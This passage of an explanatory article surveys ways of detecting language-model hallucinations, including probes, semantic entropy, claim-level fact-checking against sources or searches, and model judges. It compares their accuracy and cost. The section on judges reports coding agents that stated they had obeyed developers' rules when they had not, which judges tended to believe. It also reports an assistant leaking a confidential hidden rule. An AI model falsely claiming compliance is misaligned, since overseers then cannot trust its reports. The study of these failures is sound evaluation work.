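Even the low scores in *OpenHalDet* may overstate how well the detectors work. The researchers used the test set to decide whether higher scores from each detector indicated hallucination, which probably explains why no result in their tables is below 50%. Someone using a detector in practice would not have the labels needed to notice that it gives higher scores to sound outputs, as three of the six methods in Cherif's comparison did. Small differences between detectors also mean little on the smaller datasets. For example, the 95% confidence interval for the stated-confidence method on TruthfulQA ran from 51% to 67%.

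### From small models to frontier models

*OpenHalDet* includes a smaller experiment with Llama 3.3 70B on seven of the datasets. The best two probes still worked at that size, averaging about 80%. Stated confidence averaged 71%, ahead of the methods that compare the texts of several samples (64% to 67%) and semantic entropy (62%). This is some evidence that larger models are better at rating their own answers, but it comes from only one model, and the benchmark doesn't cover any closed models.

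Outsiders can't attach a probe to a closed model, but they can run its text through an open model and probe that model's activations. When Obeso and colleagues tried this with pairs of open models, the AUROC was usually only two to four points lower than when a probe checked its own model's text. However, such a probe relies on what the open model has learned, so it can't detect the closed model's own uncertainty. All the probes also did worse on text from larger models. A probe on a small open model would probably miss many errors by a frontier model that has learned far more facts.

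Methods that compare a model's answers can miss mistakes that the model repeats. *From Tokens to Semantics* measured how often this repetition occurs in September 2026, on seven sets of questions and tasks, using Llama 3.3 70B and three OpenAI models, the newest of which was GPT-5.4. Among the prompts that led to hallucinations, the share whose sampled answers all fell into one group ranged from 39% on ambiguous questions to 99% on financial summaries. Semantic entropy was zero in all those cases. On GPT-5.4, semantic entropy had an AUROC between 48% and 62%.

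The samples probably agreed less than they appeared to. The researchers grouped answers by the similarity of their embeddings, which are numerical summaries of meaning, instead of testing whether the answers implied each other. Two summaries that differ in a single date or amount can therefore end up in the same group. A variant that skips the grouping and uses the degrees of similarity directly scored 75% on GPT-5.4's financial summaries, compared with 49% for standard semantic entropy. So the samples must have differed in ways that the grouping missed.

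The two-answer experiment had better results, with disagreement exposing most of the errors of three frontier models. Its questions ask for obscure facts with short answers, and guesses are most likely to vary on such questions. Together, the studies suggest that comparing answers is still useful for short factual questions to frontier models but unreliable for summaries. Developers have since replaced all the models in both studies.

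### Combining signals

If the samples agree, the token probabilities may still show that the model was unsure. *From Tokens to Semantics* tests one method that relies on token probabilities alone and three that combine them with differences in meaning:

- TopK averages the uncertainty over the likeliest tokens across all the samples, and adds a term for how much the model's confidence varies from one sample to the next.
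- CoCoA multiplies the uncertainty of the main answer by its average difference in meaning from the samples.
- Gated uses semantic entropy if there are several groups of answers, and otherwise a classifier trained on token probabilities.
- Stacked trains one classifier on both kinds of signal for every prompt.

CoCoA has the same weakness as semantic entropy. If all the answers are identical, the difference in meaning is zero, and so is the product, however uncertain the tokens were. TopK can still help. When all the answers fell into one group, it typically gave hallucinations higher scores than sound answers on six of the seven datasets. But between 21% and 56% of those hallucinations, depending on the dataset, scored lower than the median sound answer. The model had made these errors consistently and with high confidence, so neither signal detected them.

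Across 26 combinations of model and dataset, Stacked had the best AUROC or tied for it in 11, and it came within five points of the best in 20. But Stacked and Gated both need labelled examples of the task. On GPT-5.4, methods that don't need labelled examples had the best AUROC or tied for it on six of the seven datasets. The best AUROC for that model ranged from 67% on ambiguous questions to 81% on reading handwritten cheques, so none of the methods was a reliable detector. The datasets had only 30 to 200 examples each, and on every one the best method's confidence interval overlapped that of at least one other method.

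The settings also mattered. Raising the sampling temperature from 0.5 to 1.2 lowered Stacked's average AUROC on ambiguous questions from 70% to 46%, but raised it from 63% to 71% on questions that require several facts. Operators therefore have to tune the settings on labelled examples for each task, even for methods that need no training.

### What the detectors cost

Most of the cost of a detector comes from generating extra text. *OpenHalDet* timed its detectors on up to 100 examples from each of four datasets, using Llama 3.2 3B:

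| Detector | Extra generations per output | Seconds per 100 examples |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0 | 4.5 |
| SAPLMA, a probe | 0 | 4.6 |
| Stated confidence | 1, very short | 10.9 |
| Self-evaluation | 1, longer | 173.9 |
| SelfCheckGPT, entailment version | 5 | 441.1 |
| Semantic entropy | 5 | 443.8 |

Semantic entropy took about 100 times as long as perplexity and was less accurate on all four models in the main comparison. Perplexity is the obvious method to try first when token probabilities are available.

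The table understates the resources probes need because it leaves out labelling. With so few examples to learn from, SAPLMA scored 58% in this trial, compared with about 72% on the same four datasets in the full benchmark. The trial's test sets were tiny, so the size of the drop is uncertain. Obeso and colleagues describe their own labelling as expensive, but they have published the data. Training a probe for one model on another model's labelled answers also worked about as well as training it on that model's own answers.

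The most accurate version of SelfCheckGPT also takes the most computation. Checking a passage of eight sentences, the average in the GPT-3 experiment, requires 20 more passages and 160 yes-or-no questions. The two-answer experiment cost $2,779 for four frontier models and five versions of each question, or roughly 3 cents each time a model answered twice and compared the results. That is affordable for one important figure but adds up over millions of chats.

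If a trustworthy text on the subject is available, checking against it can be more worthwhile than drawing more samples. When Manakul and colleagues repeated their yes-or-no check with the opening paragraph of the real Wikipedia article in place of GPT-3's 20 samples, the correlation with human ratings rose from 0.78 to 0.86.

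## Checking claims against a supplied source or searched evidence

Most systems that check an answer against a supplied text or search results first break the answer into claims, because a single verdict on the whole answer is of little use when, for example, eleven of its twelve statements are true.

### From a summary to a list of verdicts

Suppose the library summary includes the sentences "It opened in 1911 and remains much loved" and "Evening visits rose by 23%". A language model first splits them into four claims: the library opened in 1911, it is much loved, evening visits rose, and the rise was 23%. The model then rewrites each claim to make sense on its own. "It opened in 1911" becomes "The town library opened in 1911", ideally with the name of the town so that a search can find evidence about the right library.

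Next, the model drops any statement that evidence can't confirm or refute. "Much loved" is an opinion and "open on Sundays" is a recommendation, so three claims remain. For each claim, the system looks for relevant passages, either in the council's report or on the web, and a model checks whether they support it. Finally, the system combines the verdicts into a score or a list of flags.

| Claim | Checked against the report | Checked against local records |
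|---|---|---|
| Evening visits rose | Supported | Supported |
| The rise was 23% | Not supported | Contradicted (9%) |
| The library opened in 1911 | Not supported | Supported |
| Share supported | 1 of 3 | 2 of 3 |

The opening date, which is true but unfaithful, accounts for the whole difference between the two scores. A council that cares about both faithfulness and correctness could check every claim against the report first, which is cheap, and search only for the two that the report doesn't support. It would then delete the 23% and decide for itself whether to keep the date. (This order would miss any errors that the summary copied from the report.)

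### The share of supported claims

*FActScore* (2023) turned this procedure into a widely used measure. For an answer and a chosen source of knowledge, the formula is

score = claims that the source supports / all claims in the answer

A model's score is the average over the prompts it answers. The score measures support from one source, so the library summary gets 33% when checked against the report and 67% when checked against the local records.

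*OpenFActScore* (2025), an open-source version, lists three assumptions behind the formula: it is beyond debate whether the source supports a claim, every claim matters equally, and information in the source does not conflict or overlap. The second assumption is doubtful even for the library, because the council might plan its staffing around the visitor figure but not the opening date. The third would fail if a local newspaper had printed a different visitor figure from the door counter's.

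A model can also get a high score by writing very little. One safe sentence scores 100%, and prompts that the model declines to answer don't count at all. Wei and colleagues therefore added a measure of recall in 2024, when they introduced SAFE, the Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator. If an answer has S supported claims and N unsupported ones, then

precision P = S / (S + N)

recall R = S / K, or 1 if S is larger than K

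F1@K = 2PR / (P + R)

K is the number of supported claims that a reader would want. With K set at 100, an answer that consists of one supported claim has perfect precision but an F1@100 of only 2%. An answer with 80 supported claims and 20 unsupported ones gets 80%. Recall here measures how many supported facts an answer contains, not how important they are. K also has to suit the task, since 100 claims is too many to expect from a 100-word summary.

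### Searching for evidence

SAFE searches Google for evidence instead of relying on a fixed source. For each claim, a language model writes a search query, receives short extracts from the results, and uses them to write the next query. After five searches, it decides whether the results support the claim.

The choice of search engine affects the verdicts. *FactAlign* (2024) followed SAFE's procedure but searched only Wikipedia, to save money. Its counts had a correlation with SAFE's of 0.93 for supported claims but only 0.82 for unsupported ones. The developers considered the effect of the switch very small, but the unsupported claims are the ones that matter to someone trying to catch errors.

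A more serious weakness is that SAFE reads only extracts, not whole pages. If the evidence is in a table or a footnote, SAFE may reject a true claim, and an ambiguous extract may lead it to accept a false one. *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) uses a judge that opens the sources. The judge searches up to five times per claim, with five results each time, and stops once a language model considers the evidence sufficient. At each step it typically fetches up to two web pages and one PDF in full, then selects about 1,500 words of the most relevant text for the verdict. If the judge still can't decide, a model that can search the web by itself takes over.

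To test the judges, two postgraduate students checked more than 120 claims from ten answers about research papers. The students and the judges decided separately whether the cited reference was correct and whether it supported the claim.

| Compared | Agreement on the reference | Agreement on the content |
|---|---|---|
| The two students with each other | 93.5% | 92.5% |
| SAFE with the students | 94.0% | 81.8% |
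| OpenAI's web search with the students | 98.0% | 84.9% |
| The *HalluHard* judge with the students | 97.0% | 87.9% |

The new judge did best on content, but its lead over SAFE is only six or seven claims. The percentages also don't correct for chance agreement, as Cohen's kappa does. On research questions, two leading models without web search failed the content check on 74% and 84% of their claims. If the ten answers were typical, a judge that rejected every claim would have agreed with the students nearly as often as SAFE did. So there is good evidence that automatic judges can verify a reference, but weaker evidence that they can verify what it supports.

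### Error rates on hard questions with citations

*HalluHard* has 950 opening questions: 250 each on law, research papers and medical guidelines, and 200 on programming. Half of the research questions come from papers with only 5 to 30 citations. A second language model plays the user and writes two follow-up questions, so each conversation has three turns. Every prompt includes an instruction to cite sources for factual claims.

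The judge takes five claims from each response, which keeps a model from lowering its hallucination rate by writing less. Fan and colleagues count a claim as a hallucination if its reference is wrong or doesn't support its content, which is the "unsupported" sense of the word. A model that gave the library's correct opening date and cited the council's report for it would have hallucinated by this definition.

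| Questions | GPT-5.2 Thinking, no search | GPT-5.2 Thinking, web search | Claude Opus 4.5, no search | Claude Opus 4.5, web search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law | 33.5% | 35.6% | 44.8% | 33.0% |
| Research | 75.3% | 52.6% | 84.0% | 29.6% |
| Medicine | 74.0% | 48.8% | 85.6% | 29.2% |
| Coding | 32.2% | 15.8% | 25.7% | 29.0% |
| Average | 53.8% | 38.2% | 60.0% | 30.2% |

These results are from February 2026, and developers have since released stronger models, so current rates are probably lower. The averages are also hard to interpret because the coding row gives the share of responses with at least one fault, while the rows above it give the share of claims that are faulty.

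Web search halved the average hallucination rate for Opus and cut it by less than a third for GPT-5.2. Most of the benefit was in research and medicine. The rate rose by two or three points for GPT-5.2 in law and for Opus in coding, but these increases are small enough to be due to chance.

The same kind of model can have a very low error rate on easier questions. Without browsing, OpenAI measured error rates for GPT-5 Thinking of 1.1% and 1.4% on the two parts of LongFact, the prompts published with SAFE, and 3.7% on prompts from *FActScore*. With browsing, the rates fell to 0.7%, 0.8% and 1.0%. On *HalluHard*, GPT-5 Thinking averaged 65% without search. Encyclopedias cover the subjects of the older prompts well, and those tests don't require a model to name a source for each claim. An error rate is therefore informative only if readers also know which questions were asked and what standard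 of support was applied.

In law, research and medicine, the rates tended to rise from one turn to the next. Between 3% and 20% of the incorrect references in a model's first response reappeared later in the conversation, probably because the model used its own earlier text as a source. Checking the first response before the user continues could prevent some of these repeats.

### Real references that don't support the claim

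A program can easily check whether a cited paper exists. In one of Fan and colleagues' examples, a claim cites the real paper on the SimpleQA test and describes its questions as covering "time-sensitive knowledge", but the paper requires answers that don't change over time. The title, authors and year are correct, so only someone who reads the paper would notice the mistake.

Such errors are much more common than wrong references. These are the failure rates on research questions:

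| Model | Wrong reference | Content not supported |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 28.1% | 73.8% |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking with web search | 6.4% | 51.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 38.6% | 83.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 with web search | 7.0% | 29.5% |

Web search mostly solved the problem of invented references, but many claims still went beyond what their sources supported. With search on, a checker that only verified references would have caught about an eighth of GPT-5.2's hallucinated claims and a quarter of Opus's.

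Fan and colleagues suggest that part of the reason is that the models couldn't open PDFs from their search results. Many research papers are available mainly as PDFs, so a model might cite a paper after seeing only a short extract. Claude cited more encyclopedic sources and GPT cited more research papers, which may explain why Claude's content errors fell further. This explanation is plausible, but nobody tested it by giving the models the full papers.

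### Checking against a supplied document

Checking claims is simpler when the user or the system supplies the evidence. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), software finds passages relevant to a question and gives them to the model, which is supposed to answer from them. A checker can then compare the answer with those passages.

An entailment model can check whether the passage implies the claim. The passage "Evening visits rose" doesn't imply the claim "Evening visits rose by 23%", so the claim is unsupported, even though the two don't conflict. *HALT-RAG* (2025) combines several entailment models into a check that runs after the answer is complete, works with any retrieval method, and can abstain when the case is unclear.

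Other developers train a model to detect unsupported answers. HHEM, from Vectara, outputs the probability that a response is consistent with its source. Given "I am in the United States" as the source and "I am in California" as the response, it returns 0.3, because the source doesn't include the state. Lynx, from Patronus AI, is a version of Llama 3 that writes its reasoning and then a verdict of "PASS" or "FAIL". Prometheus 2 was trained on ratings of model responses and gives a score from 1 to 5.

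The third option, which needs no training, is to give a general language model the passage, the question and the answer, and ask it to rate the answer. Among other weaknesses, this judge model tends to repeat the mistakes of the model that wrote the answer.

In *Real-Time Evaluation Models for RAG*, Sardana (2025) compared TLM, a Cleanlab product, with HHEM, Lynx, Prometheus 2 and a judge prompt. TLM combines a model's assessment of the answer, the agreement among additional sampled answers, and token probabilities. Both TLM and the judge prompt used GPT-4o mini.

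| Dataset | Task | Best detectors |
|---|---|---|
| FinQA | Complex questions about financial reports | TLM and the judge prompt |
| FinanceBench | Simpler questions about company filings | TLM and the judge prompt |
| ELI5 | Simple explanations of difficult subjects | Prometheus 2 and TLM, neither very accurate |
| PubmedQA | Biomedical questions | Prometheus 2 and TLM |
| CovidQA | Questions about Covid-19 research | TLM, then Prometheus 2 and the judge prompt |
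| DROP | Counting and sorting facts in a passage | TLM, then the judge prompt |

Cleanlab's TLM was among the best detectors on all six datasets. The code for the comparison is in Cleanlab's repository, which suggests a commercial interest in the result, although Sardana lists only a university affiliation. The best detector changed with the task, and this finding is easier to trust because it doesn't favour Cleanlab. Some detectors did little better than guessing on some datasets. Lynx was compared on only two datasets because its training data included the other four.

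Sardana also counted every incorrect answer as a hallucination, so the study measures correctness rather than faithfulness to the passage. The two often coincide, as in an ELI5 example where the passage explains that certain bacteria live on the roots of legumes and the model's simplified version puts them on "corn and wheat", which is both false and unfaithful. But if an answer faithfully repeated an error in the passage, a detector that accepted it would be marked wrong.

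### Planted errors and natural ones

Newer tests suggest that a detector's results depend heavily on where the errors came from. *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (2026) tested five detectors on four datasets and scored them by F1, which combines precision with the share of faulty outputs a detector catches. The hallucinations in one dataset, HaluEval, are artificial, while those in the other three were produced by models in ordinary answers.

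On HaluEval, every detector scored above 80%, and one trained on labelled examples reached 99.6%. On the natural errors, no detector reached 70%, including the trained one. At 70% precision and 70% recall, three in ten of a detector's flags are wrong, and it misses three in ten faulty answers. Even these scores may be too high, because the researchers chose the thresholds for two of the detectors to maximise F1.

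This casts doubt on results that depend on HaluEval, including the strong ones reported for *HALT-RAG*. Artificial errors may have features that natural ones lack, and a detector can learn to recognise those features without learning to compare an answer with its source.

Training on natural errors seems to help. In *RAGTruth* (2024), GPT-4 Turbo prompted as a judge had an average F1 of 63.4%, while a much smaller Llama 2 model trained on the labelled data reached 78.7%. Both models are now obsolete. *RAGognizer* (2026) adds a detector to the language model itself. The detector scores every token, and the highest score becomes the score for the whole answer. In the paper's own comparison, it consistently beat general entailment models and had the best average AUROC on question answering, but one of the test sets came from a dataset that was also used for training.

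F1 scores from different datasets aren't directly comparable, because F1 depends on the base rate. The detector in the earlier worked example catches 80% of faulty summaries and wrongly flags 10% of sound ones. Its F1 is 43% if 5% of the summaries are faulty and 84% if half are.

### Where the pipeline goes wrong

How the system splits a summary into claims can change the score even if every later verdict is right. If it keeps "Evening visits rose by 23%" as one claim instead of separating out the figure, the report supports none of the summary's two claims rather than one of three. Splitting can also remove an error. If "Evening visits rose because the library started opening on Sundays" becomes "Evening visits rose" and "The library started opening on Sundays", neither claim mentions the cause, so both could be true even if the Sunday opening had nothing to do with the rise.

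Missing context causes errors in the next step. "Visits rose by 9%" is true of evening visits but may be false of visits in general, so a rewrite that drops "evening" can turn a true claim into a false one. The problem is especially severe in code, because a program often calls functions that it defined a few lines earlier, and a web search for one of those functions finds nothing. For their coding questions, Fan and colleagues therefore had a model review each response as a whole instead of checking separate claims.

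The search may also fail. The council's door counter may have no public record, so finding no evidence for the 23% wouldn't show that the number is wrong. The search may find a library of the same name in another town. And if the council publishes the summary, a later search could find the 23% on the council's website and count it as support.

Evidence is likely to be scarce where models most need checking. In a separate trial, Fan and colleagues asked models 350 short questions about artworks and research papers, some invented and others real but obscure. The models tended to abstain on the invented items but guess about the obscure ones. A search that finds nothing is a useful warning that a paper may be invented. To check a claim about an obscure real paper, the checker has to find and read the text.

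Small error rates also add up over many claims, as they do over many constraints. If a checker wrongly rejects 5% of supported claims, with independent errors, and the system flags any answer with a rejected claim, it will flag 46% of answers in which all twelve claims are supported. Showing the user the rejected claims and the evidence is more useful than flagging the whole answer.

### Costs and limits

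For an answer with twelve claims, SAFE makes 60 searches and at least 73 calls to a language model: one or more to split the answer, 60 to write queries and 12 to reach verdicts. The *HalluHard* judge makes between 12 and 60 searches, depending on how soon it finds enough evidence. In a trial on ten answers, its searches cost $0.11 in total, and the rest of the cost was for calls to GPT-5 mini. Using OpenAI's web search as the judge took roughly as long and cost about three times as much. The two students needed around ten hours for the same number of answers.

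Checking claims against a supplied document is cheaper than searching for evidence. One call to a judge model can assess a short answer, and an entailment model needs only a brief run for each claim. The council could reasonably check every summary against the report and pay for searches only when a claim fails.

This method doesn't suit some outputs. A birthday speech, a recommendation or a forecast contains few claims that existing evidence can settle. Typical faults in code are nonexistent packages and invented function options, and running the program would expose many of them more directly than a search. The method can also miss mistakes in reasoning, since each premise may be well supported even if the conclusion doesn't follow. It doesn't detect omissions either. If the library report's main finding were that the roof is unsafe, a summary could leave this out and still have all its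 claims supported.

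## Using another model as the judge

A search cannot settle whether "Sunday opening deserves a trial" is a recommendation, so an automatic system usually leaves that question to a judge model. Judge models can check claims as well as constraints that require judgment, but they can also guess and overlook things, so researchers have started to test them.

### Setting up a judge

*MCJudgeBench*, a test of judge models by Lee, Koh and colleagues (2026), gives the judge a prompt containing the user's instruction, the output and a numbered list of constraints. The judge must label each constraint "yes", "no" or "partial", decide each one independently, and give no credit for fluent writing if the output breaks the constraint. It must return its labels as JSON.

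The judge uses the list of constraints as a checklist. For the library summary, programs count the words and bullet points, so the checklist needs only one question: "Does the summary avoid recommendations?"

That question works better with a pass condition that decides unclear cases in advance. For example, the summary might fail if any sentence favours an action by the council, even indirectly, but pass if it only reports a recommendation from the source. *ANCHOR* (Zhu, Lei and colleagues, 2026), which tests whether coding agents obey developers' rules, gives the judge a question, a pass condition and an excerpt of relevant evidence. The judge returns "pass" or "fail" with a brief reason. The reason helps a person find the offending sentence, but it may not be how the judge reached its verdict.

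Checklists seem to improve the verdicts. *IF-RewardBench* (Wen, Niu and colleagues, 2026) had judges rank several responses to the same instruction, either by checking each constraint on a list or by comparing whole responses in pairs. With the checklist instead of pairwise comparison, Kendall's rank correlation with human rankings rose from 0.51 to 0.57 for Gemini 3 Flash and from 0.27 to 0.42 for GLM-4.6, an open model. This correlation is 1 when two rankings are in the same order and 0 when they are unrelated. People had corrected the checklists, so fully automatic ones would probably help less.

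### Judging facts from memory

A judge model can usually tell from the instruction and the output whether the output meets a constraint. To check a factual claim such as "evening visits rose by 23%", it can use only what it learned in training, unless the prompt also includes evidence such as the council's report. A model is unlikely to have learned the visitor counts of one town library.

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-source LLM Hallucination Detection with Human-like Criteria Probing*, tried to get as much as possible from the question and answer alone. Their judge is Qwen2.5 7B, a small open model. For each answer it writes its own criteria, gives each one a weight w and a score s from 1 to 10, and combines them:

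overall score = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + w₃s₃ + ...

The weights add up to 1. In one example, the judge scored the answer "Norway" to the question of which country hosted the 1948 Winter Olympics. It gave 60% of the weight to factual grounding and 20% each to temporal consistency and semantic precision. It recalled that the Games took place in St. Moritz, Switzerland, and gave an overall score of 1. The formula gives 1 only if all three criteria scored 1, yet the judge found no temporal problem in its written analysis. Its stated reasons therefore don't fully explain its score.

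The system runs the judge five times and averages the scores. Over four sets of questions, its AUROC averaged 88% on answers from Llama 3.1 8B and 90% on answers from Qwen3 8B, about ten points ahead of the next-best method in each case. Much of this performance came from training. On TriviaQA, with answers from Llama, ordinary self-evaluation scored 56%, the judge with criteria but no training scored 67%, and the trained judge scored 86%.

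The judge needs no reference answers in use, but it was trained with them. The researchers measured how similar each training answer was to the correct one and rewarded the judge for predicting that similarity. They used the same measure to label the test answers, which favoured the judge because it had learned to predict that measure. When DeepSeek-V3 labelled the test answers instead, the judge's AUROC on TriviaQA was 80.4%, almost the same as a probe's 80.0%.

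That is still a good result for a method that needs no access to the model that wrote the answer. However, trivia questions are about public facts, which the judge may have learned in training. The experiment gives no reason to expect similar accuracy on private or very obscure facts, where a council would most need help.

### How well judges check single constraints

*MCJudgeBench* contains 653 constraints and 141 responses from a small Qwen model, with human labels for each constraint. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest accuracy, at 85.8%. But a judge that always answered "yes" would score 85.0%, because the responses fully met that share of the constraints. Eight of the 11 configurations that Lee and colleagues tested scored lower.

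Macro-F1 is more informative because it averages the F1 scores for the three labels, so the rare labels count as much as "yes". Always answering "yes" would score 31%. The best judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6 with reasoning, scored 64%. Most judges had particular trouble with partly met constraints, which they labelled "yes" more often than "partial".

Wen and colleagues tested 22 judges on 6,011 responses from 16 models, including responses to system prompts and in multi-turn conversations. Gemini 3 Pro did best, with an F1 of 91% for constraints that the response met but only 68% for those it broke. Judges did best on numbers and formats, and worst on style and whether a response suited a social situation. They also did worse on responses from stronger models.

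The third test, RuVerBench, uses much longer texts. In *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) collected 2,458 pairs, each made up of an output and a requirement. The outputs are research reports averaging 7,100 tokens and records of coding agents' work averaging 49,400 tokens. Judges are scored on balanced accuracy, which averages the share of met requirements they pass and the share of unmet requirements they fail, so a judge that always said "yes" would get 50%.

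| Test and measure | Best judge | People |
|---|---|---|
| Wen and colleagues, F1 for broken constraints | 68% | 74% |
| Wen and colleagues, rank correlation | 0.61 | 0.76 |
| Peng and colleagues, research reports | 94.7% | 94.5% |
| Peng and colleagues, coding records | 89.4% | 90.5% |

In the third test, the best judges (Gemini 3.1 Pro on reports and GPT-5.4 on coding) did about as well as the human annotators when scored against labels that resolved the annotators' disagreements. One likely reason is that Peng and colleagues first removed requirements that were subjective, lacked the necessary evidence or combined several conditions. The other two tests kept requirements about style, and in *MCJudgeBench* judges also had to recognise partial compliance. The results suggest that a strong judge can replace a single human reader when a requirement is clear and covers one thing, but is less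 reliable when it is vague.

Even when a requirement is clear, a judge may answer a related question instead. In an example from Peng and colleagues, a user asked an assistant to paste a secret key. The assistant rightly refused, but cited a hidden rule it was supposed to keep confidential. The judge was asked whether the assistant had avoided revealing its hidden instructions, and it said yes because the refusal was correct.

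A judge that does well on average can also be weak on one type of constraint. In *LLM Judges Have Dark Current*, Usami, Hara and colleagues (2026) gave a compressed open model 485 pairs of answers. The model passed the overall tests, which required it to treat identical answers as equal and usually prefer the answer labelled as better. But under the stricter of two prompts, it chose the answer labelled as better in only 58 of the 154 pairs on precise instructions. Code can verify the constraints in that part of the dataset, so a program would have been the better checker.

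### Wording, batching and repeated votes

Lee and colleagues reordered the constraints in the judge's prompt, reformatted the list, or moved sections around, all without changing the prompt's meaning. Between 3% and 11% of verdicts changed, depending on the judge. Wrong verdicts became right about as often as right ones became wrong. The main problem is therefore unpredictability, since the same summary could pass or fail depending on the order of the constraints.

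Judges also gave different verdicts when given the same prompt again. Over five runs with random sampling, GPT-5.2 without reasoning was inconsistent on 9% of constraints, and Llama 3.2 3B on 35%. Letting the judge reason before answering raised macro-F1 for all four models that Lee and colleagues tested both ways, but it made three of them less consistent from run to run.

Telling the judge to read the requirement more or less strictly can have a larger effect. On the coding records, Peng and colleagues found that a prompt requiring explicit and complete compliance raised Qwen3.5-27B's score by 11.8 points but lowered Kimi K2.6's by 9.2. A prompt that works for one judge may not suit another, so developers have to test each combination of prompt and judge on labelled examples.

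Asking several questions in one call saves money because the judge reads the output only once. On research reports, batching questions had small and mixed effects on accuracy. On coding records, every model that Peng and colleagues tested did worse with four or five requirements per call, often by ten points or more. A judge could probably check a 100-word summary against several constraints at once, but one question per call is safer for a long record.

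Majority voting over repeated runs of the judge helps somewhat, but it can't correct a misreading that the judge makes every time. In *IF-RewardBench*, five votes raised GLM-4.6's rank correlation from 0.42 to 0.48, and further votes added nothing. Qwen3 32B gained only about 0.01. Peng and colleagues also found that most of the benefit came from the first three to five votes.

### When an agent says it obeyed

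Judges can accept a model's account of its own work too readily. To check the judge in *ANCHOR*, Zhu and colleagues asked five senior software engineers to label 480 checklist items as pass or fail. The engineers saw the same evidence as the judge but not its verdicts. The judge matched the engineers' majority label on 89.4% of items, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.78. The engineers agreed with one another only slightly more, with a kappa of 0.83.

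Agreement was best on items that a program could check (0.86) and worst on those about the order or priority of actions (0.69). Most of the roughly 50 disagreements followed three patterns:

| Situation | Share of disagreements | The judge's tendency |
|---|---|---|
| The agent met only part of the condition | 41% | Pass it anyway |
| The agent did the right things in the wrong order | 27% | Accept the order |
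| The agent said it obeyed but did not | 19% | Believe the statement |

In all three patterns, the judge was more lenient than the engineers. The third pattern covers only about ten items, too few to estimate how often it happens in general. This error is still worrying, because a model's output can include a statement that it follows the instructions when it doesn't. For example, a summary might begin "Here are three points, with no recommendations" and then recommend opening on Sundays.

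Removing such statements before the judge reads the output might help, as might requiring the judge to quote the action that satisfies the condition. Splitting "report the changed files, the commands and the test results" into three questions would make it harder to pass a partial answer. Zhu and colleagues didn't test these remedies. They also used only one judging set-up, so other judges may be more or less lenient.

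### Stable verdicts that miss the change

A judge that gives the same verdict under every prompt may simply be ignoring the text. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, therefore propose two conditions for a valid judge. Its verdict should stay the same after an edit that doesn't affect what it is judging, and should change after an edit that alters the correct verdict. They measure these with two scores:

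S = share of irrelevant edits after which the verdict stays the same

R = share of relevant edits after which the verdict changes

Neither score is very informative alone, because a judge that always outputs "pass" has an S of 1 but an R of 0, while one that changes its verdict after every edit has an R of 1 but an S of 0.

The experiment tested whether scientific claims went further than their evidence. Suppose a door counter suggests that evening visits may have risen at one library. Reordering the clauses of that claim shouldn't affect the verdict. But "evening visits may have risen at all libraries" covers more than the evidence does, and "evening visits have definitely risen at this library" is too certain. Chen and colleagues call the first a change of scope and the second a change of strength. Three human annotators decided which edits made a claim go further, so the test didn't depend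 on another model's judgment.

Each of the seven judges graded the claims on a scale, and the researchers chose a cut-off for each judge that kept S at 0.90 or higher. On average, the judges kept their verdict after about 95% of the irrelevant edits (S = 0.945) but changed it after only 32% of the relevant ones (R = 0.319). They responded to 38% of changes in scope and 26% of changes in strength. Removing a hedge such as "may" changed the verdict 21% of the time.

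The best judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, had an R of 0.56, and the worst, Llama 4 Scout, had 0.09. Most of the seven judges were small or inexpensive models, so stronger ones may do better. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that a judge may also have noticed an edit and lowered its grade without crossing the cut-off. This would count as no reaction, so R could understate what the judges noticed. But a lower grade doesn't help someone who relies on the pass or fail verdict unless it changes that verdict.

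The results concern overstated claims and may not apply to other faults, but the method is easy to copy. The council's developer could take 20 sound summaries, add a recommendation to each and count how many verdicts change. Reordering the bullets in the same summaries would test whether the judge's verdicts are stable.

### Judging a model's own output

Developers often use the same model, or a close relative, to write and to judge. Lee and colleagues cite 2024 work by Wataoka and colleagues which suggests that judges give higher scores to text that has low perplexity for them, meaning text to which they assign high probability. A model usually assigns high probability to its own output, and it may do the same for a similar model's output. Judges may therefore prefer their own output partly because it is familiar.

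This bias is a problem for fact-checking. If the model wrote "23%" because its training made that figure likely, a judge with similar training may also rate it as plausible.

*MCJudgeBench* provides only weak evidence of how much this matters. Qwen3.5 4B was among the most accurate judges of responses from another small Qwen model, and Lee and colleagues suggest that the family relationship may have contributed. But a judge that always answered "yes" would score close to Qwen3.5 4B's 85.3%, so general leniency would explain the result just as well.

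AUROC can't fully show whether a judge favors its own model's answers. In one trial by Yang, Zhang and colleagues, a Qwen2.5 7B judge had an AUROC of 89% on answers from Qwen2.5 7B itself, within the range of its results for other models. But AUROC here compares sound and faulty answers from the same model, so if the judge gave every Qwen answer one extra point, the AUROC would stay the same while more faulty answers would pass a fixed threshold. Using a judge from a different model family is a sensible precaution, but the two models' errors may still be correlated.

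### Why a second judge adds less than expected

Suppose two judges each miss a share p of faulty outputs. If their errors are independent, the chance that both miss the same fault is p². Real judges often find the same outputs difficult. The correlation between their misses, ρ, measures this:

ρ = (joint miss rate − p²) / (p(1 − p))

The numerator is the excess over what independence would predict, and the denominator is the largest possible excess, which occurs when both judges miss exactly the same faults. Rearranging gives

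joint miss rate = p² + ρp(1 − p)

If two judges each miss 20% of faulty summaries, the share that both miss is 0.04 + 0.16ρ, where ρ is the correlation between their misses. That is 4% for independent judges, 12% at a correlation of 0.5 and 20% at a correlation of 1. Of the 20 summaries that the first judge misses out of 100 faulty ones, an independent second judge would catch 16, while one with a correlation of 0.5 would catch eight.

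The second judge also adds false alarms. Take the earlier example of 1,000 summaries, 50 of them faulty, and a detector that misses 20% of the faulty ones and flags 10% of the sound ones. Two such judges, with a correlation of 0.5 for both kinds of error, would give these results:

| Rule | Faulty summaries caught | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| One judge | 40 | 95 | 30% |
| Flag if either judge objects | 44 | 138 | 24% |
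| Flag only if both object | 36 | 52 | 41% |

The council would have to decide whether catching four more faulty summaries is worth 43 more false alarms.

Several studies have measured how strongly judges' errors are correlated. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), the average correlation between pairs of judges was 0.39. A standard formula converts this into an equivalent number of independent judges:

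effective number = k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

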